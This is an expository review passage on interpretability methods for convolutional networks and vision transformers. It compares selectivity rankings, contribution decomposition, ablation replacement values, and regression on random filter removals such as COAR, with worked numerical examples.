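In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) built a system that stores statistics about each part of a network in a fixed format, the Manifestation Unit. A user can then ask in plain language which filters detect dogs. To test the answers, they changed the filters the system returned. The network has three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 128 filters and classifies 84.66% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly.

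The ranking starts from each filter's mean activation on each of the ten classes. Dividing these means by their sum gives shares $p(c)$, and the selectivity is

$$s = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log 10}$$

where *H* is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. The result is 0 for a filter that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a filter that responds to only one. As printed, the formula gives one number per filter, but the paper also quotes separate scores of 0.92 for "dog" and 0.31 for "cat" for filter 81 in the last convolutional layer. The team must have used some further step to get a score for each class.

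Early on, a search for cat filters returned that filter, and amplifying it raised the network's confidence in the dog class. The team therefore added a rule that a search for a class returns only filters whose highest score is for that class.

For the removal test, Chouman and colleagues took 100 images per class that the network classified correctly and set eight of the filters retrieved for that class to zero. (A table in the paper gives 1,000 images per class, but that is probably the total, since CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images per class and the network misclassifies some of them.) Accuracy fell from 100% to 61.7%, while removing eight random filters lowered it by 3.6 points. Removing retrieved filters lowered accuracy more than removing random ones by 11.2 points with three filters, 25.3 with five and 34.7 with eight. For deer, the difference was only 4.7 points.

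In the second test, the team tried to switch the network's prediction from one class to another. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of classes, they multiplied the activations of eight filters for the target class by 30, 50 or 70. A trial succeeded if the prediction switched to the target and the target's probability rose by more than 0.1.

| Choice of filters | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Selectivity, with the rule about the highest score | 76.3% |
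| Selectivity alone | 58.9% |
| Random | 6.7% |

Selectivity alone accounts for 52.2 of the 69.6 points that separate the full method from random choice, and the rule adds the other 17.4. The main removal test compares only the full method with random filters, so it doesn't show whether the rule also matters for removal.

The paper's counts are slightly inconsistent. It reports 80% success at a factor of 70, which is 72 of the 90 pairs, but also that 25 pairs failed at every factor, so at most 65 could have succeeded at any factor. Perhaps the two counts come from different source images. The advantage over random filters is too large for this discrepancy to matter.

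Amplifying a filter by a factor such as 50 takes it far outside its normal range. In one of the paper's examples, a filter has a mean activation of 0.128 and a standard deviation of 0.048. Multiplying by 50 raises the mean to 6.4, about 130 standard deviations above normal. A filter that changes the prediction when amplified this much can still be unimportant on ordinary images. If it normally adds 0.1 to a logit that is 3 below the highest, removing it changes almost nothing, but multiplying it by 50 adds another 4.9 and changes the prediction. Amplification shows which class a filter pushes the prediction towards, but removal is better evidence that the network relies on the filter.

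Even the removal test uses a fairly lenient comparison, because Chouman's team removed the same number of random filters but apparently did not match them by layer. Like the joint ablation of the μ-lasso's selection, it also does not test the order of the filters within the set. And a search based on class preference would miss a suppressor like filter *b*, which responds to water whether or not there is a boat.

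### What a filter does for the output

A filter's activation shows what it responds to, but not how later layers use the response. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, compared rankings based on activations with rankings based on *contributions*, which include the filter's effect on the output. They call the method CODEC. It computes a filter's contribution to a logit *y* on one image as follows:

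1. Start from a baseline image, such as a blank one, and blend it into the real image in ten equal steps.
2. At each step, record how much each cell of the feature map has changed since the last step, and multiply the change by the gradient of *y* with respect to that cell.
3. Add up the products over all steps and all cells.

For a single cell with activation $h_j$, this is

$$C_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{10} \left.\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\right|_{k} \left(h_j^{(k)} - h_j^{(k-1)}\right)$$

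With enough steps, a layer's contributions add up to the difference between the logit on the real image and the logit on the baseline, as long as no path skips the layer.

In the boat network, the logit is *a* − *b*, and an image with both boat and water has *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1. Filter *a* contributes 2 to the logit, *b* contributes −1 and the idle filter *c* contributes 0, so removing them one at a time changes the logit by −2, +1 and 0. A ranking by marginal correlation puts *c* first.

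In a nonlinear network, a filter's contribution can differ from the effect of ablating it. In the next table, two hypothetical filters each rise from 0 on the baseline to 1 on the image.

| Logit | Contribution of each filter | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2$ | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| The smaller of 1 and $x_1 + x_2$ | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

In the first row, the logit needs both filters, and in the second, either one is enough. The contributions are the same because the method divides credit for a joint effect equally. A contribution therefore doesn't generally predict what happens when a single filter is removed, although Melander and colleagues call it a direct causal measure. Unlike a correlation, it depends on the network's actual computation.

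The team computed how much each of ResNet-50's filters contributed to the winning logit on 50,000 ImageNet images. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active components, to express each image's contributions as a combination of *modes*, each a weighted group of filters. A second autoencoder did the same for activations. The two fitted their data about equally well, with average R-squared values of 0.85 and 0.84. For each class, the team picked the mode that correlated best with the class and removed the filters with the largest weights in that mode.

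Ablations were more targeted with contribution modes than with activation modes, because eliminating a class took fewer filters. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of a layer's filters, chosen from the two best modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and barely affected the others. In ResNet-50, 2% is about 5 filters in the narrowest blocks and 41 in the widest. Keeping only the selected filters left a network that could recognise little except black widows. The ablations became much more effective between the sixth and seventh of the 16 blocks. The paper mostly shows the size of the advantage over activations in plots, without giving numbers.

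The same comparison also covered a vision transformer, an architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches. In the deeper half of the network, for one of the three layer types tested, removing the units selected by the activation modes hurt *other* classes more than the target, so units that are highly active for a class can evidently work against it.

In ResNet-50's early layers, filters with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, because the same filter raised the logit at some positions and lowered it at others. A regression on map summaries gives such a filter a single coefficient, which could be close to zero even though the filter has large effects at individual positions.

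Melander's team built its modes from positive contributions only, so a suppressor like *b* would not appear in them. Unlike Bau's team, it tested the ablations on images from the same collection it used to fit the modes, though this applies equally to both kinds of mode. The comparison did not include regression coefficients, which lie between the two because a regression uses the network's output but not its gradients. Computing the contributions for all 16 blocks took 4.1 hours on one graphics card, or 1.3 hours with a simpler formula that multiplies activation by gradient. That is fast enough that an analyst with access to the gradients may not need a regression.

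### What to put in a filter's place

Removing a filter means replacing its activations, either with zeros or with other values. Some vision transformers have *registers*, extra slots that don't correspond to any part of the image. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) tests several replacements for register activations. The results below are for the smaller version of a model called DINOv3. Segmentation means labelling each part of an image.

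| Replacement for the registers | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Zeros | 25.4% | 47.6% |
| Mean over many images | 62.1% | 78.6% |
| Noise with the same mean and variance | 62.0% | 78.6% |
| Registers from another image | 62.0% | 78.6% |

The other replacements show that the network only needs the registers to have plausible values. Zeroing alone would have suggested that they hold vital information about each image. But when Parodi and colleagues applied mean replacement to the slot that summarises the whole image, accuracy fell to 0.1%, as it did with zeros.

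The opposite can happen in convolutional networks. Morcos and colleagues found mean replacement significantly *more* damaging than zeroing in their CIFAR-10 networks. A likely reason is that zero is a normal value after a ReLU. Suppose a filter's activation is 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest. Zeroing changes its activation on only 10% of images, while mean replacement changes it on every image, to 1, a value the filter never takes.

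"Setting a filter to zero" is ambiguous. Morcos's team set the feature map to zero, while Zhou's team set the filter's weights and bias to zero, and the two can differ if batch normalisation follows the filter. Suppose a filter's output averages −4 with a standard deviation of 2. Batch normalisation subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation (leaving aside its learned adjustments), so a constant output of 0 becomes +2, and the filter is active everywhere instead of off.

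The choice of replacement also determines which regression ranking an ablation can confirm. Take a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, and a filter with weight *w* whose map mean has average *m* and standard deviation σ over the dataset. The typical size (root mean square) of the change in the logit is

- $|w|\sqrt{m^2 + \sigma^2}$ when zero replaces the filter's value,
- $|w|\,\sigma$ when the average replaces it,
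- $\sqrt{2}\,|w|\,\sigma$ when the value from a random other image replaces it.

The second expression is the size of the standardised regression coefficient, and the third gives the same ranking. Zeroing can give a different one:

| Filter | Weight | Average | Standard deviation | Change with zero | Change with average | Change with another image's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
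| Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |

Filter P's output is nearly constant across images, like the registers. The network depends on its usual value, but the regression absorbs that value into the intercept and ranks P below Q, whereas zeroing the filters ranks P first. Neither ranking is wrong, because the regression measures only the effect of differences between images, while zeroing also measures the effect of what all images have in common.

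In earlier layers, replacing a filter's output with its mean can have a different effect from replacing it with its value on another image, because the later computation isn't linear. Resampling from other images seems the better default, since the filter produces each of those values on some image. But it can still produce unrealistic combinations of filter outputs. If filters F and G respond identically on every image, any replacement that changes F alone creates a state that no image in the dataset produces.

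### Filters that cover for each other

When either of two filters is enough on its own, as in the second row of the contribution table, removing one at a time gives both a score of zero. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that different units represented some features redundantly, which made the network more robust to damage. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that removing single units can give misleading results because of this redundancy.

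The removal method may have affected the dispute over selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) notes that Zhou's team confirmed the earlier result for single filters, but that its removal of several filters suggested selectivity is mildly beneficial. In that experiment, the team repeatedly removed the filter whose loss most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five filters lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while random removals had a negligible effect.

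Abbasi-Asl and Yu accounted for redundancy by measuring the effect of removing each filter again after every deletion. They repeatedly deleted the filter whose removal reduced accuracy least, and removed 102 of the 256 filters in AlexNet's second layer while accuracy stayed at 54% or above, compared with 57% for the full network. They had sorted the filters by eye into 30 groups with similar patterns, and the procedure tended to keep at least one from each group. Deleting one of two duplicate filters has little effect on accuracy, but the other then becomes important, so the procedure keeps it. A single ranking made at the start would have scored both as unimportant.

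A layer with 512 filters has 130,816 pairs, so removing random subsets and fitting a regression to the results is more practical than testing every pair.

Training also affects how much removing a single filter can show. When Zhou's team trained a layer with dropout, which switches off random filters during training, removing any one of that layer's filters afterwards did much less damage. The information was more spread out, so a small ablation effect in such a network doesn't mean that a filter is unused. Removing a filter from a finished network also can't show what it did earlier in training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity matters for learning in the first epochs.

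### Comparing coefficients with ablation effects

An analyst can check a regression ranking by fitting the regression to a whole layer, ablating a random sample of, say, 50 filters, and comparing the results with the filters' coefficients. The comparison should use standardised coefficients, new images, and replacement values from other images. It should also record the signed change in the logit, because measuring accuracy instead could miss a wrong sign, like the one ridge regression gives G.

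Filters that never respond have coefficients and ablation effects of zero, which can make the agreement between the two look much better than it is. If half the filters in a layer are silent, the rank correlation between the sizes of the coefficients and the sizes of the effects is about 0.86, even if the two are unrelated among the other half. The analyst should leave silent filters out and compare layers separately. A regression adds little unless it also does better than another baseline, the sum of each filter's absolute weights, which Zhou and colleagues found to predict both overall damage and damage to the worst-hit class.

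Good agreement on the sample would justify using the coefficients to predict, for similar images, the effect of removing any single other filter in the layer. It wouldn't justify predictions about removing several at once, because when two filters are redundant, removing either one can have a small effect and removing both a large one. It also wouldn't show whether a filter acts directly or through later filters, since ablation measures the total effect.

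Disagreement is harder to interpret. The regression may have given a high rank to an idle filter such as *c*, or the ablation may have missed a filter that has a backup. If the ablation replaced activations with zeros, the cause may be a nearly constant filter like P. Repeating the ablation with another replacement value, and then with pairs of highly correlated filters, would help distinguish these cases.

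Agreement also doesn't carry over to other images. Take the logit that multiplies a wheel filter by a road filter, and replace each filter's value with its average:

| | Standardised coefficient | Typical change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel filter, indoor photographs | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| Road filter, indoor photographs | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wheel filter, street photographs | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Road filter, street photographs | 0.10 | 0.10 |

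The regression and the ablation agree closely in both collections, even though the ranking reverses between them.

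## Regression on randomly removed filters

An analyst who removes filters to check a regression can also put the removals into the regression itself. The procedure is to switch off a random set of filters, run the network, record the output, and repeat this thousands of times with a new random set. A linear regression then predicts the output from which filters were on:

$$\hat y = b_0 + \sum_k b_k z_k$$

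The predictor $z_k$ is 1 if filter *k* was on during the run and 0 if it was off. The analyst sets these predictors at random, whereas in the earlier regressions the images determined them.

### What random switching changes

In the dataset with equal numbers of boats and streets, the water filter has no effect on the logit, but regressing the logit on the filter's summary gives a coefficient of 8, because the logit is 8 on the boats and 0 on the streets. If a coin toss determines whether the filter is on in each run, it is on for about half of the boat pictures and half of the street pictures. The mean logit is then about 4 whether the filter is on or off, so the coefficient is close to 0, and it gets closer as the number of runs grows. The content of the image still affects the logit, but it is independent of the coin toss.

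Random switching also separates filters that always respond together. For the identical filters F and G, with weights of 3 and −1, there are four possible runs on an image where both activations are 1:

| F | G | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2 |
| on | off | 3 |
| off | on | −1 |
| off | off | 0 |

The logit averages 2.5 with F on and −0.5 with F off, a difference of 3. For G the averages are 0.5 and 1.5, a difference of −1. These differences are the true weights, which can't be determined from the activations alone. If a separate coin toss sets each switch, the switches are uncorrelated apart from chance. If every run removes the same number of filters, any two switches have a correlation of −1/(*N* − 1), or −0.0004 for 2,306 filters.

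When filters are switched on and off independently, $b_k$ estimates the average effect of filter *k* over random removals of the other filters, which is the mean output with the filter on minus the mean output with it off. When each filter is on in half of the runs, this average is the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power from game theory, as Butler, Agarwal and colleagues note in *ProxySPEX* (2025).

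The effects of F and G add up, so the average is the same however many filters the analyst removes. When filters interact, the average depends on how many the analyst removes. For example, if a logit is 1 when at least one of two filters is on and 0 otherwise, the first filter matters only in runs where the second is off. If the logit is 1 only when both are on, the first filter matters only in runs where the second is on.

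| Share of filters removed | Coefficient if either is enough | Coefficient if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the filter itself | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A filter with a backup ranks low when few filters are off and high when most are.

### Linear filter ensembles

Sándor, Pável and Csató (2020), in *Pruning CNN's with linear filter ensembles*, used random removals to decide which filters to delete. They were worried about pairs of filters whose effects cancel. If one filter adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing either one alone shifts it by 5, so a test that removes one filter at a time rates both as important.

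They score one layer at a time. For a layer with *N* filters:

1. Draw 10*N* random masks, each of which switches off 30% of the layer.
2. For each mask, compute the network's mean loss $L$ (its error on the training images) and rescale it to $s = 1 - (L - L_{\min})/(L_{\max} - L_{\min})$, so that the best mask scores 1 and the worst scores 0.
3. Regress $s$ on the masks by least squares, and use the coefficients as the filters' importance.

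This only partly corrects for opposing pairs. Suppose the loss rises by 5 whenever exactly one filter in the pair is missing. Switching off one filter then raises the loss by 5 in the roughly 70% of runs where the other is on, and lowers it by 5 in the 30% where the other is off. The average effect is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2, which is less than the increase of 5 from removing one filter alone, but more than the zero change from removing both.

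The regression has no intercept, and every mask leaves the same number of filters on, so each coefficient also includes an equal share of the average score. Even an idle filter therefore gets a positive coefficient. Only the order of the coefficients within a layer is meaningful, and the rescaling means that coefficients from different layers can't be compared.

The first test was the XOR problem, in which the inputs are points in a plane and the label is the sign of the product of their two coordinates. The smallest network that solves it has three hidden neurons. Sándor's team trained networks with ten hidden neurons, pruned them to three, retrained them, and counted a run as a success if accuracy reached 95%.

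| Procedure | Successful runs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Train three neurons from scratch | 40.4% |
| Prune ten to three at random | 39.8% |
| Prune ten to three by score, all at once | 82.6% |
| Prune ten to seven, five, then three by score | 88% |

Random pruning does no better than starting with three neurons, so retraining alone can't explain the higher success rates. But the comparison does not include removing neurons one at a time, which was the method the team set out to improve on.

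On CIFAR-10, they removed 60% of the parameters of a 110-layer ResNet and 64% of its arithmetic, and accuracy fell from 94.05% to 93.48%. A rival method had removed 53% of the parameters from a similar network, and accuracy rose from 93.68% to 93.85%. That method ranks filters by how far their weights lie from the geometric median of the layer and does not use the output. As with Jordao's pruning, the retraining makes it hard to tell how much the ranking contributed.

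### COAR: a regression for every image

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) switch off filters from all layers at once and fit a separate regression for each image. They call the method COAR, for component attribution via regression, where a component is any part of the network that an analyst can switch off, such as a filter.

Let $f(x, R)$ be the network's output on image *x* after an analyst switches off the filters in the set *R*. Any simpler function that predicts this output from *R* is a component model. A component attribution is the linear kind:

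$$f(x, R) \approx b + \sum_{k \notin R} w_k$$

Each image has its own $b$ and its own scores $w_k$. COAR draws *m* random sets $R_1, \dots, R_m$ of equal size and picks the values that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \Big( b + \sum_{k \notin R_j} w_k - f(x, R_j) \Big)^2$$

The output is the correct-class margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. It is positive when the network classifies the image correctly. Shah and colleagues switch a filter off by setting its weights to zero.

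To test the scores, they removed new random sets of filters and correlated the predicted margins with the actual ones, image by image:

| Network | Filters | Share removed | Ablations per image | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |

(An appendix gives 2,344 filters for the ResNet-18.) On ImageNet, the best of four rival methods, which removes one filter at a time, reached 0.34. The test favours COAR somewhat, because the new ablations remove 5% of the filters, like the ablations used to fit COAR. Single removals measure the effect of a filter while all the others are in place, which is evidently a poor guide to its effect when over a thousand others are missing.

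COAR's larger number of runs doesn't explain its advantage. It still did better with a fifth of the ablations, which on ImageNet means 20,000 runs, fewer than the 22,720 needed to remove every filter once. (With fewer runs than filters, least squares has no unique solution, so the software must have used some penalty or stopping rule to choose one.)

The squared correlations are 0.55 and 0.42, so the sum of the filters' scores accounts for roughly half of the variation in the margin. On CIFAR-10, using only a fifth of the ablations lowered the correlation from 0.70 to just 0.65. Most of the unexplained half there probably comes from interactions between filters, which this regression wouldn't capture even with more runs.

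Noise is a bigger problem on ImageNet, which has 4.4 ablations per filter, compared with 22 on CIFAR-10. If half of the variation is additive, the ratio of a typical score to its standard error is about the square root of the number of ablations per filter, or 2.1 on ImageNet and 4.7 on CIFAR-10. A ratio of 2.1 is enough to find the top filters, but the order in the middle of the ranking is doubtful.

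One exact collinearity also remains, because every run has the same number of filters on. Adding 0.01 to every score and lowering $b$ to match therefore gives identical predictions. This doesn't change the order of the filters, but a score slightly below zero need not mean that the filter does harm. Deciding whether to remove each filter by a separate coin toss would solve this.

### From image scores to edits

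To choose filters for a whole class, Shah's team compares each filter's scores on a set of target images *T* with its scores on a set of reference images *Q*, using the t-statistic for two samples:

$$\tau_k = \frac{\bar w_k(T) - \bar w_k(Q)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_k^2(T)}{|T|} + \dfrac{s_k^2(Q)}{|Q|}}}$$

Here $\bar w_k$ and $s_k^2$ are the mean and variance of the filter's scores in each set, and $|T|$ and $|Q|$ are the numbers of images in the two sets. Removing the filters with the highest $\tau_k$ should lower accuracy on the target images, and removing those with the most negative $\tau_k$ should raise it.

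The statistic rewards consistency as well as size. Take 10 target and 50 reference images. A filter whose scores average 0.5 on the target and 0.1 on the reference, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both sets, gets $\tau$ = 3.8. Another averages 1.1 and 0.1, a larger difference, but with a standard deviation of 1.5 it gets only 1.9. A value of 3.8 is not proof of anything by itself, since one or two of 22,720 filters would exceed it by chance even if the scores followed a bell curve and no filter differed between the sets. The evidence comes from removing the chosen filters and testing the network on new images:

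| Aim of the edit | Filters removed | Target accuracy before | Target accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 | 66% | 20% |
| Recognise waterbirds photographed on land | 210 | 64% | 83% |
| Recognise blond hair on men | 26 | 47% | 85% |
| Ignore a planted trigger | 25 | 37% | 84% |

The first three edits were made to ResNet-50s with 22,720 filters. The first made the network forget the fence class. It left overall accuracy intact and also worked on sketches of fences. The second edited a network trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in which most waterbirds in the training images appear on water. Such a network relies partly on the background, so it does worst when bird and background don't match. Removing 210 filters raised accuracy on the worst group without lowering the average. The third edit, for blond men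 in a dataset of celebrity photographs, lowered overall accuracy by 5 percentage points.

In the fourth edit, half of the "airplane" images in the CIFAR-10 training set had a small blue square in one corner, and the network had learned to classify any image with the square as an airplane. The team computed scores for ten images, each with and without the square, so that the two versions differed only in the square. Heat maps suggest that the 25 filters the team removed respond to the square.

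The method also corrects individual mistakes. Removing three filters changed the ResNet-50's answer on one image from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen". Shah and colleagues could correct the model's answer on every misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set this way, one at a time, with a median loss of 0.2% in overall accuracy. In a fifth experiment, they removed 300 weight vectors from a vision transformer that misclassified objects with words written over them, which raised its accuracy on such images from 51% to 89%.

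This is strong evidence that the selected sets matter for the targeted behaviour. The experiments don't test whether a ranking that needs less computation would have found sets that work as well. Removing the eight filters with the largest activation-based coefficients for "chain-link fence" would be an obvious comparison.

### Attention heads and the share removed

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, adapted COAR to models that answer questions about pictures. The components are attention heads, which pass information from one part of the input to another. They asked which heads carry information from image to text when the model names the main object in a picture.

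Removing one head at a time revealed little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the logit on 80% of the images. The team therefore switched off a random 75% of the heads in each of 10,000 runs per image. A switched-off head receives an average over 100 other images instead of the actual image, which avoids some of the artefacts of zeroing. They fitted an elastic net, a regression with both ridge and lasso penalties, to 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest. The average R-squared on the held-out runs ranged from 0.77 to 0.92 across ten models. This is well above COAR's results for filters, perhaps because there are far fewer heads and a head without the image still receives the text.

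To check the ranking, Kim's team started with all heads off and switched them on in order of their coefficients. This recovered 80% of the logit with fewer heads than ordering them by single removals or by attention weights (how strongly each head attends to the image). In the reverse test, they started with all heads on and removed the top ones. They had to remove many more heads to bring the logit down to 20%, so the models evidently have backup heads.

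The rankings were better when the team removed more than half of the heads than when it removed fewer. The two-filter example predicts this, since a head with one backup gets a coefficient of 0.05 when 5% of the heads are removed and 0.75 when 75% are removed.

A convolutional network may not tolerate losing such large shares of its filters. In Shah and colleagues' ResNets, zeroing 15% of the filters lowered accuracy a lot, and scores from a network that can hardly classify anything may be a poor guide to the intact one. Halving the activations of the selected filters disrupts the network less than zeroing them. With this change, the correlation on CIFAR-10 was above 0.75 for most shares from 1% to 40%, probably because the effects of small changes to a network are closer to additive.

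Removing only a small share of the filters in each run also makes the estimates less precise. A switch that is off with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 at 5% and 0.25 at 50%. If the unexplained variation is the same, an analyst who removes 5% of the filters needs about five times as many runs as one who removes half to reach the same precision.

### Adding interactions

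The coefficients depend on the share removed because the regression has no terms for interactions. If either of two filters is enough, the logit is exactly $z_1 + z_2 - z_1 z_2$, and if both are needed it is $z_1 z_2$. A regression that includes the product $z_1 z_2$ recovers these formulas whatever share is removed, given enough runs. But 22,720 filters form about 258 million pairs, far too many to estimate one by one.

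Butler and colleagues narrow the search for interactions by assuming a hierarchy, in which a strong interaction among several components usually comes with strong effects of smaller groups of those components. They fit boosted decision trees, which are good at finding this pattern, to random removals and then extract the most important interactions. They applied this to the attention heads of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, three layers at a time, with accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history as the output. Pruning by the interactions left the model more accurate on new questions than pruning by lasso coefficients did. Interactions within a layer made up a larger share of the total in later layers, so an additive ranking may be least reliable there. Filters could behave differently from attention heads, and the trees work less well when interactions don't follow the hierarchy.

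*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for one kind of interaction, in which backup heads take over when an analyst removes the primary heads that normally perform a task. It evaluates each scoring method by the probability that a true backup ranks above a head that isn't one. This probability was 0.665 for the best score computed from the intact model, 0.758 when each head was scored after removing the primary heads, and 0.941 when each head's effects in the two states were compared. Adding the comparison with the intact state improves the ranking most because it isolates the interaction, while a score from either state alone mixes it with the head's other effects. However, the analyst has to know the primary heads beforehand, and these figures come from a single model.

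In *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, a study outside image classification, Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026) criticise COAR and similar methods for assuming additive effects. They replace the linear regression with a small flexible network and use its derivatives to measure interactions between two or three inputs. But they perturb the input particles of the network being explained, not its internal parts, so the approach remains untested on filters.

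The basic design is also common outside work on filters. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) groups COAR with LIME, which fits a linear model to altered inputs, and with datamodels, which fit one to random subsets of the training data. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies the design to the steps of a language model's written reasoning, and the number of runs it needs grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

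### Runs, images and averages

The main practical obstacle is the number of runs. The fence edit used 10 target and 50 reference images. At 100,000 ablations per image, that is 6 million runs, whereas a regression on activations would need 60. Scoring all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would take 5 billion runs. Kim and colleagues report 0.81 hours per image on one graphics card, or about 160 hours for 200 images. Scoring a whole dataset directly also takes many runs. One pass of Sándor's method through the 688 filters of a ResNet-20 takes 6,880 masks, or about 310 million runs if each mask is tested on all 45,000 training images.

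An analyst who only wants a ranking for a class can skip most of this computation. If every image goes through the same ablations, averaging the least-squares scores over the images gives exactly the same result as averaging the outputs and fitting one regression, though this doesn't hold for the lasso or the elastic net. The analyst can therefore run each random removal on a few randomly chosen images of the class and regress the change from the intact network's output on the switches. Because the removals are independent of the images, sampling the images this way introduces no confounding. It adds some noise, which the analyst can reduce with more removals.

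Averaging over images requires choosing them, so a ranking from random removals depends on the probe dataset, like any other ranking. Averaging can also hide a filter's opposite effects on different images, which is one reason to compute separate scores for at least a sample of them.

### Activations or switches

The table compares the cases from earlier sections. The last column assumes the analyst zeroes a random 5% of the filters. Activations are 1 unless the row implies otherwise.

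| Case | Regression on activations | Regression on switches |
|---|---|---|
| Water filter that the network ignores | 8 | 0 |
| F and G, with weights 3 and −1 | any pair that adds up to 2 | 3 and −1 |
| Filter P, weight 1, nearly constant at 10 | 0.1 (standardised) | 10 |
| Filter *x*, which has a backup | 1 | 0.05 |
| Edge filter E, with later filters C and W included | 0 | 5.4 |
| Wheel and road filters, indoor photographs | 0.1 and 1 | 0.095 and 0.095 |
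| Wheel and road filters, street photographs | 2 and 1 | 1.9 and 1.9 |

Regression on the switches gives better results in most rows. The wheel and road filters, whose order reversed between the two collections, now tie in both, which matches their ablation effects. The size of their effect still depends on the photographs.

Removing filters from all layers at once can make early filters that act through long chains of later filters look less important than they are. The edge filter E, for example, has a total effect of 6 but acts only through C and W. One or both of these are off in about 10% of the runs, which lowers E's coefficient in the table to 6 × 0.95² = 5.4. With half of the filters off, the coefficient would be 1.5. Sándor's method avoids this problem because it masks one layer at a time.

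The two regressions differ for filter P because zeroing its output also removes its usual value. Replacing P's output with its average, as Kim's team does for heads, would reduce the difference.

Experiments also suggest that a component's activations only weakly predict the effect of removing it. Kim's team found no significant correlation between a head's coefficient and its attention to the image. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) distinguishes how informative a channel's activations are about the correct answer from whether other channels in its layer can replace it. In trained networks the two were only weakly related, and replaceability more reliably predicted the damage from removing a channel. A regression on activations can therefore rank a channel highly because it is informative, even if removing it would do little damage.

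A regression on activations remains the only option for someone who has recorded activations but can't alter the network. Someone with full access could use it to shortlist filters with little compute, if its top filters are usually among the top filters by random removal. Fitting both regressions to the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 would test this, and the network is small enough to make the 50,000 ablations practical.
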